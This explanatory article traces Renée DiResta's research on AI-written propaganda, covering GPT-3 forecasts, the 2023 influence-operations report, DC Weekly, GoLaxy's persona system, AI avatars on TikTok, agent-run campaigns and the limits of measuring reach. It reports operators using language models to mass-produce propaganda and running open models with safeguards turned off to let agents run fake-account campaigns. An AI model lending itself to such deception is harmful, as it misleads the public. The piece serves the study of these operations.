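# Renée DiResta on AI Chatbots, Persuasion and Personalized Propaganda

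## What DiResta forecast from GPT-3, and how the forecast held up

Renée DiResta is an associate research professor at Georgetown University who studies propaganda and online manipulation. In 2018, at the request of the leaders of the US Senate's intelligence committee, she led an investigation into the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization whose staff posed as Americans on social media. In June 2019 she became technical research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online platforms. DiResta says Stanford wound the center down in 2025 under political pressure, including lawsuits and congressional subpoenas. Her book *Invisible Rulers* (2024) examines how influencers, algorithms and online crowds shape public opinion. Since 2020 she has also argued that AI systems that can write will make propaganda cheaper, better written and harder to detect.

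An influence operation is an organized effort, often covert, to shape what a target audience believes, discusses or does. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a report that DiResta co-wrote, narrows the term to covert or deceptive efforts. Under that definition, the message may be true or false, and the operator may be a foreign state or a domestic politician. Operators may want to persuade people, stir up those who already agree with them, or draw attention away from an awkward story. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency used Facebook to organize both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic center in Houston.

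Until recently people had to write all of this by hand. The Internet Research Agency's team of 400 produced almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A language model, an AI system trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next, can do this writing instead. A user gives it an instruction or an opening paragraph (a prompt) and gets back a plausible continuation. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI released in a test version in June 2020, could produce tweets, news stories and essays this way.

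### The 2020 articles and "deepfake text"

The Stanford Internet Observatory got research access to GPT-3 that year. In *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, an interview from Georgetown's McCourt School, DiResta recalls that her team quickly saw how propagandists could use it. She made the argument publicly in a September 2020 article for The Atlantic, *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite*, parts of which GPT-3 wrote.

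The article opens with "Alice Donovan," a freelance journalist invented by Russian military intelligence. In 2016 she began pitching stories to the left-leaning website CounterPunch, which published several. After a newspaper reporter tipped off the editors, they reviewed her work and found that she had plagiarized some of it from Sophia Mangal of the Inside Syria Media Center. Mangal did not exist either, and the center was a front. Its "journalists" filed as many as three or four stories a day, and their profile photos belonged to other people.

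DiResta's forecast follows from how that operation was exposed. Its agents had too much to write, so they copied from others and recycled their own material, and anyone with a search engine could find the originals. By 2020 the Russians had fixed the photo problem by using AI-generated faces for the invented authors at PeaceData, a newer front. But PeaceData still had to hire real American journalists to write original articles, and some of them later told interviewers how the operation worked. A model that writes original text on demand would remove the need to hire them. DiResta expected that operators "far less sophisticated than the Russian government" would in time mass-produce fake tweets and op-eds.

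DiResta acknowledged that GPT-3 tended to ramble and that its longer outputs could slide into nonsense, though a person could polish them quickly. She also noted that very few of the Syria center's articles had reached a mass audience, which better prose does not change. She guessed that readers would stop judging texts one at a time and rely instead on whether a verified person stood behind them. She disliked parts of that future because it would give platforms more power and squeeze out legitimate anonymous speech.

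She also wrote an essay for Wired on what she called "deepfake text," which she considers harder to identify than fake images or video. The Atlantic article gives one reason, which is that a search can find the source of a copied paragraph but not of a newly generated one, because it has no source. Goldstein and colleagues give a statistical reason. A generator can leave faint regularities in the fine detail of an image for software to detect, but a short post is far more compressed and has little room for them. The detection tools of 2022 did not work on texts as short as a typical social media post, and Goldstein and colleagues expected them to do worse as models improved. In one experiment they cite, participants could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones only slightly better than chance.

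### The 2023 report

DiResta's fuller forecast came in January 2023, in a report she wrote with Josh Goldstein, then a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and four others. The report grew out of a yearlong collaboration between OpenAI and the two university centers, and an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts. They described their scenarios as possibilities rather than inevitabilities, but they had high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations. To work out how, they used a scheme from the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates the actors behind a campaign from their behavior and their content.

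The report argues that if text costs less to produce, more people can afford to run a propaganda campaign, and firms that sell propaganda as a service gain an edge by automating. Its example is a Harvard medical student who wanted to see whether machine-written comments could pass for the public's. In October 2019, when Idaho asked its citizens for comments on a change to its Medicaid program, he submitted some written by GPT-2, the weaker predecessor of GPT-3. Volunteers in a follow-up survey could not tell them from comments written by people. According to the report, a political operator could do the same.

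They also worked out when automation pays. Let *W* be the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *R* the number of machine drafts the same person can review in an hour, and *p* the share of drafts good enough to use. A reviewer then gets *pR* usable posts an hour, against *W* for a writer. If running the model costs next to nothing, the machine is cheaper whenever *pR* > *W*, or in the report's form:

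*R*/*W* > 1/*p*

If only one draft in five is usable, the operator still saves money as long as a person can read more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. At a wage of $10 an hour, for example, a writer who produces 10 posts an hour costs $1 per post. A reviewer who reads 100 drafts an hour and keeps 20 costs 50 cents per post. This is why the authors thought that even the mediocre models of 2022 would suit some unsophisticated campaigns.

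Cheap text changes how propagandists operate mainly by letting them produce more of it. They can flood a comment section, or test many versions of a message on one platform before spreading the best ones to others. Goldstein and colleagues point to a field experiment in which researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators. GPT-3 wrote half of the emails and students wrote the other half. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails only slightly less often on some topics, and the response rates were indistinguishable on others. The report also anticipated tactics that human staff could hardly carry out at scale, such as fake accounts that hold conversations and chatbots that try to persuade people one at a time.

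The authors expected language models to improve content where propagandists write for a culture they know poorly. Investigators have caught foreign operators through a misused idiom or a repeated grammatical error, and have caught whole networks because hundreds of accounts posted the same sentence. A model can write fluently in the target group's idiom and word every post differently. To demonstrate this, the authors took the most retweeted post from a Ghana-based operation with links to the Internet Research Agency, an outraged message about a police video. They showed a language model a few sample tweets and asked for a new one to go with the same link. The generated tweet was as angry as the original and at least as fluent.

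DiResta mostly describes audience tailoring, which means writing in a group's idiom. In the McCourt School interview, she speaks of convincing language for "a particular community or audience." Individual personalization means adapting the message to data about one person. The 2023 report also considers this. Software might copy the Facebook profiles of likely sympathizers into a model's prompt, or a chatbot might adjust its argument to the person typing. Writing a new article for each combination of demographic traits falls between audience tailoring and individual personalization. The report expresses much less confidence in these finer-grained methods. Whether they are worth using, according to the report, depends on how well a model can tailor a message from limited data and how much more persuasive the result is than one or a few good articles written by people. Evidence for audience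 tailoring therefore does not settle whether individual personalization works.

The report then describes how defenders can counter each of the four things a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to spread its output, and an audience the text can sway.

| Stage | Example of a measure | Difficulty the authors saw |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Developers make its output detectable | Propagandists switch to models without the marking |
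| Access to the model | Providers restrict who may use it and for what | Every provider has a commercial reason to be lax |
| Spreading the content | Platforms demand proof that a human is posting | Cheap hired labor can pass the test, and passing may make a fake account more credible |
| Forming beliefs | Institutions teach media literacy | People may come to distrust legitimate content as well |

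The authors endorsed none of these measures and thought none was a complete solution. OpenAI conceded in its summary of the report that propagandists will probably turn to open-source models even if companies keep their best ones private.

Parts of the analysis quickly became outdated. The authors' open questions included when easy-to-use writing tools would reach the public, and their table for 2022 recorded no free online tool that could generate top-quality text at scale. But OpenAI had launched ChatGPT some weeks before the report appeared.

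### A propaganda site that switched to AI

DC Weekly, part of a Russian influence operation, soon provided a test of the forecast. It looked like a Washington news site, with a professional template and fictional journalists. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it in December 2023. It had planted more than a dozen invented stories, such as the claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated that claim. The site probably ran ordinary news to make such stories look credible.

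The case is valuable because the operators changed their method partway through. Until September 20, 2023, they copied articles nearly word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day, they had a language model rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. They occasionally published the model's notes to its users by mistake, and one note named GPT-3, which DiResta had tried three years earlier. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the two periods using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. They had collected the site's posts before the exposure became public.

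After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier stretch before the switch. Wack and colleagues chose that stretch as the baseline because production had fallen in the two months before the switch, and comparing against those months would have exaggerated the increase. They cannot rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as staff or budget. Still, the increase fits the 2023 forecast about scale well. The leaked notes show that the operators also used the model to score source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

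The range of topics also seems to have widened, though the evidence is weaker. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that sorts the articles' vocabulary into 28 topics and estimates how much of each topic an article contains. They then calculated the entropy of that mix, which is higher when an article is spread more evenly across topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 percent, which they describe as almost double. Because they averaged over single articles, the figure mainly shows that a typical article mixed more topics, which is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole became broader. They also used a separate classifier that scores from 0 to 1 how strongly a text fits a label, and its scores showed a clear shift in subject matter between June and October. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while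 it fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. The war in Gaza began that October, but the rise in guns and crime remained after they controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They leave open whether the operators wanted this shift or it was a side effect of the new method.

To measure persuasiveness, the team ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and had respondents read from one period or the other. They then asked how much respondents agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially over the baseline. The older, copied articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents found the site practically as credible whichever period's articles they read.

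That agrees with an earlier and larger experiment. In *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 Americans and found that propaganda written by GPT-3 persuaded readers nearly as well as real propaganda from Iran or Russia. So the operators of DC Weekly got far more text with no measurable loss of persuasiveness. The 2023 report had also said that the text might get better, and it did not. But DC Weekly is a poor test of that idea, because the report predicted improvement where foreign propagandists write clumsily for a culture they do not know. Before the switch, these operators had barely written at all, and much of what they published was written by American partisans who knew their readers.

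DiResta's prediction about detection was half right. After DC Weekly switched to AI-generated text, searches for its sentences no longer led to an original, as she had said in 2020. But the operators gave themselves away by leaving the model's notes in the text and reusing pictures from the source articles. Exposure stopped them only briefly, and within months near-identical sites posing as news outlets from other American cities had appeared. The case doesn't show whether cheap text draws newcomers into propaganda, because the site's operators belonged to an established Russian operation.

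The leaked notes also include instructions for tailoring articles to a political camp, the kind of audience tailoring DiResta had described. One note describes an article as critical of US support for the war in Ukraine and cynical about the government and NATO. Another describes a slant in favor of Republicans and Donald Trump. Wack and colleagues quote no notes that refer to an individual reader, and they cite other research that had found limits to how much individual personalization helps.

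## AI personas and AI-generated influencers

DC Weekly put invented bylines on its articles, but many influence operations depend on fake people who post and reply on social media. In an October 2025 episode of the Lawfare podcast, *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), DiResta described how the Internet Research Agency staffed such accounts. The agency hired people in their twenties and gave each a specific American persona to play, such as a Black woman of a certain age or a young right-winger. They posted in the first person and sometimes got slang wrong, especially when they posed as African Americans. To avoid such mistakes, they copied other people's material, which gave investigators another way to find them. For example, staff who played young conservatives put their own logos on memes from the activist group Turning Point USA.

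### Personas that answer back

A language model removes both problems, as DiResta predicted in 2020. By 2025 she was also paying attention to the non-text parts of AI personas, which are fake identities whose text, face or voice comes from AI. Early AI-generated faces had visible flaws, but newer image generators can show the same invented person in many poses, on vacation or with an invented family.

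An AI persona can also reply to everyone who responds to it. The Internet Research Agency's automated accounts could not hold a conversation, and its human staff could hold only a limited number. DiResta expects manipulation through text and personas to matter more in the long run than fake audio or video, because it changes how people deal with one another.

The AI-generated personas DiResta saw on X, formerly Twitter, were much simpler. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Mindless Reply* (2024), she described the most common AI-generated fake account there as a "reply guy," a persona with no opinions of its own that echoes the posts it replies to. A reply guy doesn't have to win an argument, because enough agreeing replies can create what she calls a "majority illusion," in which a view looks more common than it is. Carl Miller of the British think tank Demos says in the same article that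 influence operations usually flatter people's existing views and then try to make use of them.

When a conversation broke the underlying model's rules, a reply bot sometimes revealed itself by posting the model's refusal, in words such as "as a large language model, I cannot." DiResta's team at Stanford looked for these refusals, which often came from accounts promoting cryptocurrency. The best-known phrase stopped being a useful clue once people started posting it as a joke.

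### GoLaxy's leaked documents

The podcast was mainly about GoLaxy, a Beijing company with far more ambitious plans for AI personas. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institution, founded the company. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University had obtained 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents, which an unhappy employee had apparently leaked. (Brett Goldstein is not the Josh Goldstein who wrote the 2023 report with DiResta.) According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), the documents list China's main spy agency among the organizations GoLaxy has worked for, and former US officials said American intelligence had confirmed this. GoLaxy says it is independent of the government and denies building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or to elections.

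The documents describe a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. It collects 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese app WeChat, tens of millions of items from the Chinese platform Weibo, four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook. The company says it uses this material to build profiles of individual people, with psychological models that Benson has not been able to check. Software then looks for the message most likely to produce a given result with a given target. The company also needs accounts to deliver the message, and Brett Goldstein noticed how many lines of the documents deal with hiding these accounts so that platforms do not remove them.

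In The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he contrasts this with his own work a decade earlier, when he sorted people into clusters using 10 or 20 variables, such as region, race and income. GoLaxy's personas were each supposed to suit one target, which would be individual personalization, the method about which the 2023 report had expressed the least confidence.

It is less clear how much of the system used generative AI. Most of the dated documents come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and Brett Goldstein told Rozenshtein and colleagues that the designs they describe rely on older kinds of neural network. He and Benson inferred the move to generative AI from GoLaxy's website, which mentioned a partnership with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* went further, reporting that GoLaxy had created personas with tools including DeepSeek's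 reasoning model and had allegedly used them before Taiwan's election in January 2024, but DeepSeek did not release that model until a year after the election.

The documents also differ a great deal in how much activity they show from one place to another, as the account in The New York Times makes clear:

| Target | What the documents describe | What is known beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 2020 | GoLaxy identified some 180,000 Twitter accounts and pushed messages that played down opposition to the new national security law | The company claims success, but nobody has tested the claim |
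| China's Covid policy | Fake Facebook accounts amplified Elon Musk's praise of the policy | It made little visible difference, and public opposition later forced China to change course |
| Taiwan, December 2023 | GoLaxy recommended messages that it or others could use to exploit divisions before the election | It is unclear whether GoPro generated or distributed any propaganda |
| United States | GoLaxy claims profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, and says it tracks more than 2,000 public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters | Officials saw no sign of a GoLaxy campaign there |

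In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Brett Goldstein and Benson wrote that GoLaxy was already running operations that slip AI-generated propaganda into everyday discussion. The leaked documents support a narrower claim. If the company's own account is true, it ran campaigns in Hong Kong and over Covid, and the Covid campaign used fake accounts much as Russian troll farms had. The persona that studies one person and adapts to them appears only as a design and a sales pitch. An analysis by the Taipei research group Doublethink Lab likewise deals with the scope and intent of the work on Taiwan, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Vanderbilt has since published the documents as *The GoLaxy Documents* (Goldstein and Benson), so others can check these readings.

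DiResta also read GoLaxy's documents and saw an admission that China was well behind Russia in getting an audience to engage. She said that leaked Chinese documents tend to contain boasts about how many messages a contractor has posted, but little about how people responded.

Brett Goldstein worries anyway, partly because of an experiment his team ran more than a year before the podcast. The team took people's details from LinkedIn, had a language model write each person an email about presenting a paper at a distant event, and followed up with a phone call in an AI-generated voice. Between 70 and 80 percent clicked through. Goldstein did not say how many people took part or how many would have clicked on a generic email. It is also much easier to interest someone in a speaking invitation than to persuade them of a political opinion. DiResta agreed that AI makes it significantly easier to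 target prominent people with precise messages. She compared this to spearphishing, in which an attacker uses tailored messages to trick a chosen victim.

### AI-generated influencers before the 2026 midterms

GoLaxy wanted its personas to stay hidden, whereas an AI-generated influencer is an AI persona that posts publicly as a content creator and tries to build a following. DiResta was talking about human influencers when she explained that they make good propagandists because people trust them, seeing them as fellow members of the community rather than professional media.

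Hundreds of AI-generated influencers supporting Donald Trump appeared on TikTok before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The New York Times began tracking them in January and found at least 304 accounts, in an investigation that The Star reprinted as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026). Researchers at Purdue University found another dozen on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and the security company Alethea found nine on YouTube. None of the accounts the Times reviewed disclosed that they were AI-generated. They showed good-looking men and women talking to the camera about the war in Iran, abortion or the "radical left."

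Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views. Trump reposted content from one account, a platinum-blond avatar that had more than 51,000 followers and made unfounded claims about California's governor. Bots may have inflated the engagement, but the comments suggested that many users took the avatars for real people.

These accounts made mistakes that AI was expected to eliminate. Different avatars used the same awkward caption, and some called Trump their favorite "presidont." The avatar that Trump reposted had a heavy foreign accent in its first two posts and an American one the next day. Another account changed its avatar's appearance six times over 37 videos. One of the Purdue researchers thought this might be an attempt to suit different audiences. The accounts still found viewers, although the operators evidently didn't bother to correct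 the English or vary the captions, which any good language model could have done.

Nobody has established who ran the accounts. Experts told the newspaper that they could not easily distinguish a hired content farm from a foreign influence operation or an experiment. TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts, found "zero indication of covert influence operations," and concluded that they belonged to spammers looking for engagement. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible. Zuhair Lakhani, whose company Doublespeed runs synthetic influencers for advertisers, estimated that each post cost between $1 and $3 to generate, so even a small income from a popular account could cover the cost of many failures.

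A second investigation also suggested a financial motive. In *Pundit by Prompt*, a July 2026 report for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Turner (2026) identified over 300 accounts, channels and similar assets that posted or promoted AI-generated commentary on world affairs. More than 150 of them used a recurring cast of invented experts, one of whom appeared on 154 channels. More than 140 YouTube channels instead carried deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of real people, including the television host Rachel Maddow. Much of the commentary was factual and unbiased, but criticism of the West and praise of China recurred.

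Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators or confirm that the assets formed one network. They thought the operators probably shared tools for making videos, because many channels used the same characters and templates. Their evidence for a commercial motive includes the frequent low-effort videos about gold, silver and investing. By the time they published, more than 200 of the YouTube channels were gone. This case is harder to classify than the TikTok one, because a spammer who finds that anti-Western videos make money may publish similar material to a propagandist.

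### Campaigns run by AI agents

Governments were experimenting with AI personas in the same months. In September, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* on campaigns run by AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with little human direction. The operators downloaded Chinese models that anyone can modify, and in most cases turned off the safeguards. They released hundreds of agents, which opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. US officials said this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

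Officials and researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to those countries' governments and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities. They posted memes and attacks on the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. According to ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer reprint of the same story, nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts during the first half of the year. One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, used agents to create thousands of accounts that discussed Israel's coming national elections. Some posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

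Much of this comes from unnamed officials, but an August report by Meta gives it some support. Meta identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI, without giving details, and called the experiments a "technically significant development."

The people who knew the campaigns also described them as crude. The whole Iranian network had fewer than 80,000 followers, while one pro-Trump avatar on TikTok had 51,000. DiResta recalls that some of the Internet Research Agency's accounts reached several hundred thousand each, in years when no platform was looking for them. The agents clearly saved labor, since they opened accounts and coordinated posts as well as writing them. The campaigns also bear out OpenAI's warning that propagandists would turn to open models, because no company can shut off a model that runs on someone else's computers. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), an essay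 DiResta published two weeks after the story broke, treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

### What AI adds to a false identity

People have run successful false identities without AI. In November 2025, X added a panel showing where an account is based, and some of its loudest "MAGA patriot" accounts turned out to be in India, Pakistan, Nigeria or Eastern Europe. DiResta's *On the Internet No One Knows You're a "MAGA patriot" in Lagos* explains these accounts through supply and demand. Her example is a group of teenagers in Veles, Macedonia, who ran websites full of ads in 2016 and did not care about the politics. They tried generic viral content and stories about both sides of the Democratic primary, then wrote more pro-Trump stories after finding that those drew far more traffic.

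DiResta argues that X has made this business easier by paying popular accounts a share of its advertising revenue and selling the blue checkmark without seriously checking who the buyer is. Someone in Lagos can take part by posting a steady stream of outrage under a patriotic username with an eagle emoji. DiResta also says that progressives fall for fake accounts too, and that the Internet Research Agency was very successful at posing as Black activists. But studies have repeatedly found that the audience for commercial political junk is concentrated on the American right. This would explain why the New York Times found no left-leaning counterpart to the TikTok avatars. It also fits the Iranian exception, because a government doesn't need its posts to make money and can attack Republicans even if that pays less.

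If anonymous text accounts could already find this audience, the demand existed before AI. AI's main contribution is probably to video. An operator abroad who could once pretend to be a Texan only in writing can now do it on video, with a face and an accent. AI also makes the videos cheaper. Bensinger and Thompson (2026), in *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, found that a progressive group had paid more than 100 real people up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living. At Lakhani's estimate, $30 buys 10 to 30 avatar videos.

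Human performers can still draw large audiences. One of those paid creators posed as a struggling young man near Dallas, and one of his videos drew nearly 3 million views. Other businesses combine the two methods by having paid actors perform scripts written by AI. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes "ghost creators" whose nearly identical videos attacking Democrats reach millions of viewers.

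### Labels and watermarks

One response is to tell viewers which content AI made. Developers can build a watermark into a model's output, a signal that software can recognize later, and platforms can put visible labels on posts. DiResta used to support both. In October 2025, she said that watermarking "doesn't work as well as people want it to" during *Disinformation and Online Media Manipulation*, a Council on Foreign Relations webinar for local journalists.

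Part of her reason is that dishonest people can avoid it. Some open models will never add a watermark, and anyone can remove the record of a picture's origin by taking a screenshot. Honest users will leave the record in place, so the system works best on pictures from people who aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Her other reason came from seeing platforms try labeling. A photographer took a real picture of Mount Fuji and cleaned it up with Adobe software, and one of Meta's apps labeled it as AI-made. Viewers want a warning when someone has changed an image deceptively, but the label indicated only that the photographer had used the software. A genuine photo can also mislead, as when people attached real pictures of India to posts about wildfires in Brazil. DiResta fears that if labels appear on everything, people will ignore them, as Californians ignore the cancer warnings posted in almost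 every business.

Graphika's findings give her some support. Most of the YouTube videos that Sadek and Turner examined carried an AI label, yet the channels still gained subscribers, and some viewers asked the invented experts questions. Without a comparison group, the findings can't show how many other viewers the label deterred.

DiResta was more positive about X's location panel, which gives users information about the person behind an account. She thinks platforms can offer such signals while protecting anonymity. But some of the exposed accounts blamed errors or VPNs, which disguise where a user is connecting from, and X employees said the feature still needed work.

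## Why DiResta says reach matters more than content

Labels and location panels only help people who have already come across a fake account, and DiResta first wants to know how many people have. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026), she writes that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact," a point her Stanford team made constantly when it studied influence operations.

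She had applied this to AI two years earlier. In May 2024 OpenAI disclosed that five covert propaganda networks had used its tools, a day after Meta reported six covert operations on its own platforms. In *Propagandists are using AI too*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, Goldstein and DiResta (2024) accept that AI makes propaganda much cheaper to produce. But someone still has to get it in front of people, whose attention is limited. On social media that usually takes a recommendation algorithm or an influencer with a large following. Campaigns with neither are "often just tweeting into the void." The number of accounts or posts reflects the operators' effort, so researchers have to measure the audience separately.

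Most of the operations disclosed that spring had little effect. People ignored some of the material because it was spammy, and in one case users called out the fake accounts. One exception, a network with apparent links to a political party in Bangladesh, had 3.4 million followers across 98 Facebook pages. Goldstein and DiResta therefore want platforms to keep looking for operations and removing them before they grow. They also warn against exaggerating the effect of these operations, which can convince voters that trolls are everywhere or that a badly run influence operation made a candidate lose the election.

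### The 2022 midterm data

DiResta's main example comes from the weeks before ChatGPT's release. On October 26, 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company gave outside researchers the posts from six networks of fake accounts it had removed. All six had posted about the coming US midterm elections. Technical signals linked three of them to China and three to Iran, though such signals do not prove a government was involved.

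In *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (2022), DiResta, Cryst and colleagues counted 705,864 tweets from inauthentic networks, of which 592,333, or about 84 percent, received no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements, such as likes and retweets. They concluded that real politicians, influencers and members of the public still dominated the conversations these accounts had tried to enter.

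| Network | Apparent origin | Accounts | Tweets | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10Votes | Iran | 5 | 5,832 | The main account's top tweet had 612 engagements |
| EvenPolitics | Iran | 37 | 109,410 | Few people seem to have shared its website's articles on other platforms |
| Follow Back Resistance | Iran, possibly Israel | 16 | 24,579 | 1,359,772 likes |
| Florida anti-Rubio | China | 3 | 396 | The top tweet had 78 likes |
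| #LeadFromWithin | China | 22 | 255,604 | 486,189 likes |
| Pro-China | China | 1,872 | 310,043 | Its tweets about the election got little engagement |

The total combines very different networks. The pro-China network produced 44 percent of the tweets but wrote mostly about Hong Kong, Taiwan and other foreign affairs, so its failures are weak evidence about the midterms. Follow Back Resistance produced under 4 percent of the tweets and averaged about 55 likes per tweet. Its accounts joined a community of Trump's opponents who follow anyone who follows them, and one persona, "Alicia Smith," gained more than 24,000 followers that way.

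The 84 percent figure probably also makes the networks look weaker than they were, because many of the tweets were retweets. The #LeadFromWithin accounts retweeted one author, Lolly Daskal, 12,396 times. On Twitter, a like on a retweet normally goes to the original post, so a retweet can have no likes of its own even if many people saw it.

Likes also don't measure how many people saw a post, since most readers don't react and other fake accounts can supply likes. Some accounts post where people will see them anyway. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) described at least 686 AI-run accounts that replied to real users' posts about US elections. Anyone reading down the thread would see those replies, whether or not they liked one.

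Counting likes on one platform can also miss what happens elsewhere. The main 10Votes account, which posed as a progressive advocacy group, had only 2,244 followers on Twitter. But a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, a Washington television station quoted one of its tweets, and Senate candidate John Fetterman replied to thank it for its support. A Reddit account that appears to belong to the same group had a high user score and seemed to help moderate a political forum. DiResta and colleagues reported all of this and still judged the networks' reach to be small. That judgment seems right, but it rests more on their wider reading of the networks than on the number of tweets without likes.

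### X's 2026 takedown

In late August 2026, X said it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, blaming data centers for high electricity prices and strain on the grid. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) implied in its headline that the posts had an effect. Its first sentence said only that the accounts had "tried to influence Americans," but the next paragraph added that Chinese propaganda appeared to have "infiltrated American circles."

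X did not say how many people had seen the posts, what tied the accounts to China or what the other 199,800 were doing, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, searched a database that keeps posts from suspended accounts. He identified at least 59 of the accounts, none of which had any engagement. A search for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots returned 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill concluded that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers." X's announcement had 3.2 million views.

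Linvill's search didn't cover all 200 accounts, but OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion in June about a campaign he considers clearly connected. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) traced it to a team that probably worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The team used ChatGPT to make comments and cartoons about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available in future years. Fake accounts posted them on X with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity." It put the campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* says this category is for campaigns that stay isolated on a single platform.

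The operators knew they needed an audience. In one of their work reports, which they had ChatGPT edit, they planned to create Facebook personas with believable daily lives, have accounts promote one another, mix ordinary posts with paid ads, and repeatedly test which topics and formats worked.

Americans turned against data centers that year. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61 percent opposed new ones in their area, up 12 points from February and March. But people had reasons of their own, such as their electricity bills. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had just frozen construction there, said he was responding to constituents and that China had nothing to do with it. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, noted that every report he had seen of Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a technology company with an interest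 in building them. That interest is a good reason to doubt claims that the propaganda worked, but less of a reason to doubt OpenAI's finding that it failed, because that finding did not help the company's case.

DiResta complains that outsiders can no longer check such announcements properly. Twitter and other platforms used to share removed posts with researchers, and the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations between 2019 and 2024. A platform can see login patterns and devices, which may show where a network operates from but not always who runs it or whether it achieved anything. Outside researchers can follow an operation across several platforms. They sometimes found that an alarming network had drawn little attention after months of "yelling into the void."

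The lack of data also makes it hard to check claims that propaganda has stopped. In October 2026, many people, including Ukraine's president, said Ukrainian drone strikes on the data centers of Yandex, a Russian technology company, had disabled Russian propaganda bots. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (2026), DiResta replied that a real chart showed a steep drop in automated internet traffic, but that much of the evidence about propaganda was anecdotes about social media feeling more pleasant.

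### What cheap AI content has achieved

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report from the research company Graphika, compares the known cases of AI use in influence operations with the 2023 forecast by DiResta, Josh Goldstein and their co-authors. It found that AI had made operations faster and larger, as forecast, but that the content was often poor, with broken text, stiff video presenters and watermarked profile pictures. One Chinese network used AI to summarize articles from the state broadcaster CGTN and posted the summaries on websites that hid their source, but some of the pictures still carried the CGTN logo. Judging by engagement, the operations' ability to reach real people "remains limited."

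Sadek and Fulde-Hardy could only study operations that somebody had caught. Sloppy operations are easier to catch, so the sample might be missing more careful ones.

Two of their cases also show how hard it is to measure reach. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels that praised China and criticized the West, had produced more than 4,500 videos with AI voiceovers and collected 120 million views. The videos averaged up to about 27,000 views each, yet some had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. The viewers may also have been fake, or they may have been real people who watched without commenting. CopyCop, a Russian operation, runs hundreds of imitation news sites. Its posts received minimal engagement, but the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference concluded that the operation had achieved very high visibility.

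The 2023 report used Camille François's scheme of actors, behavior and content, which has no separate category for reach. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy mention a proposal to add a "D" for distribution.

### How propaganda reaches people

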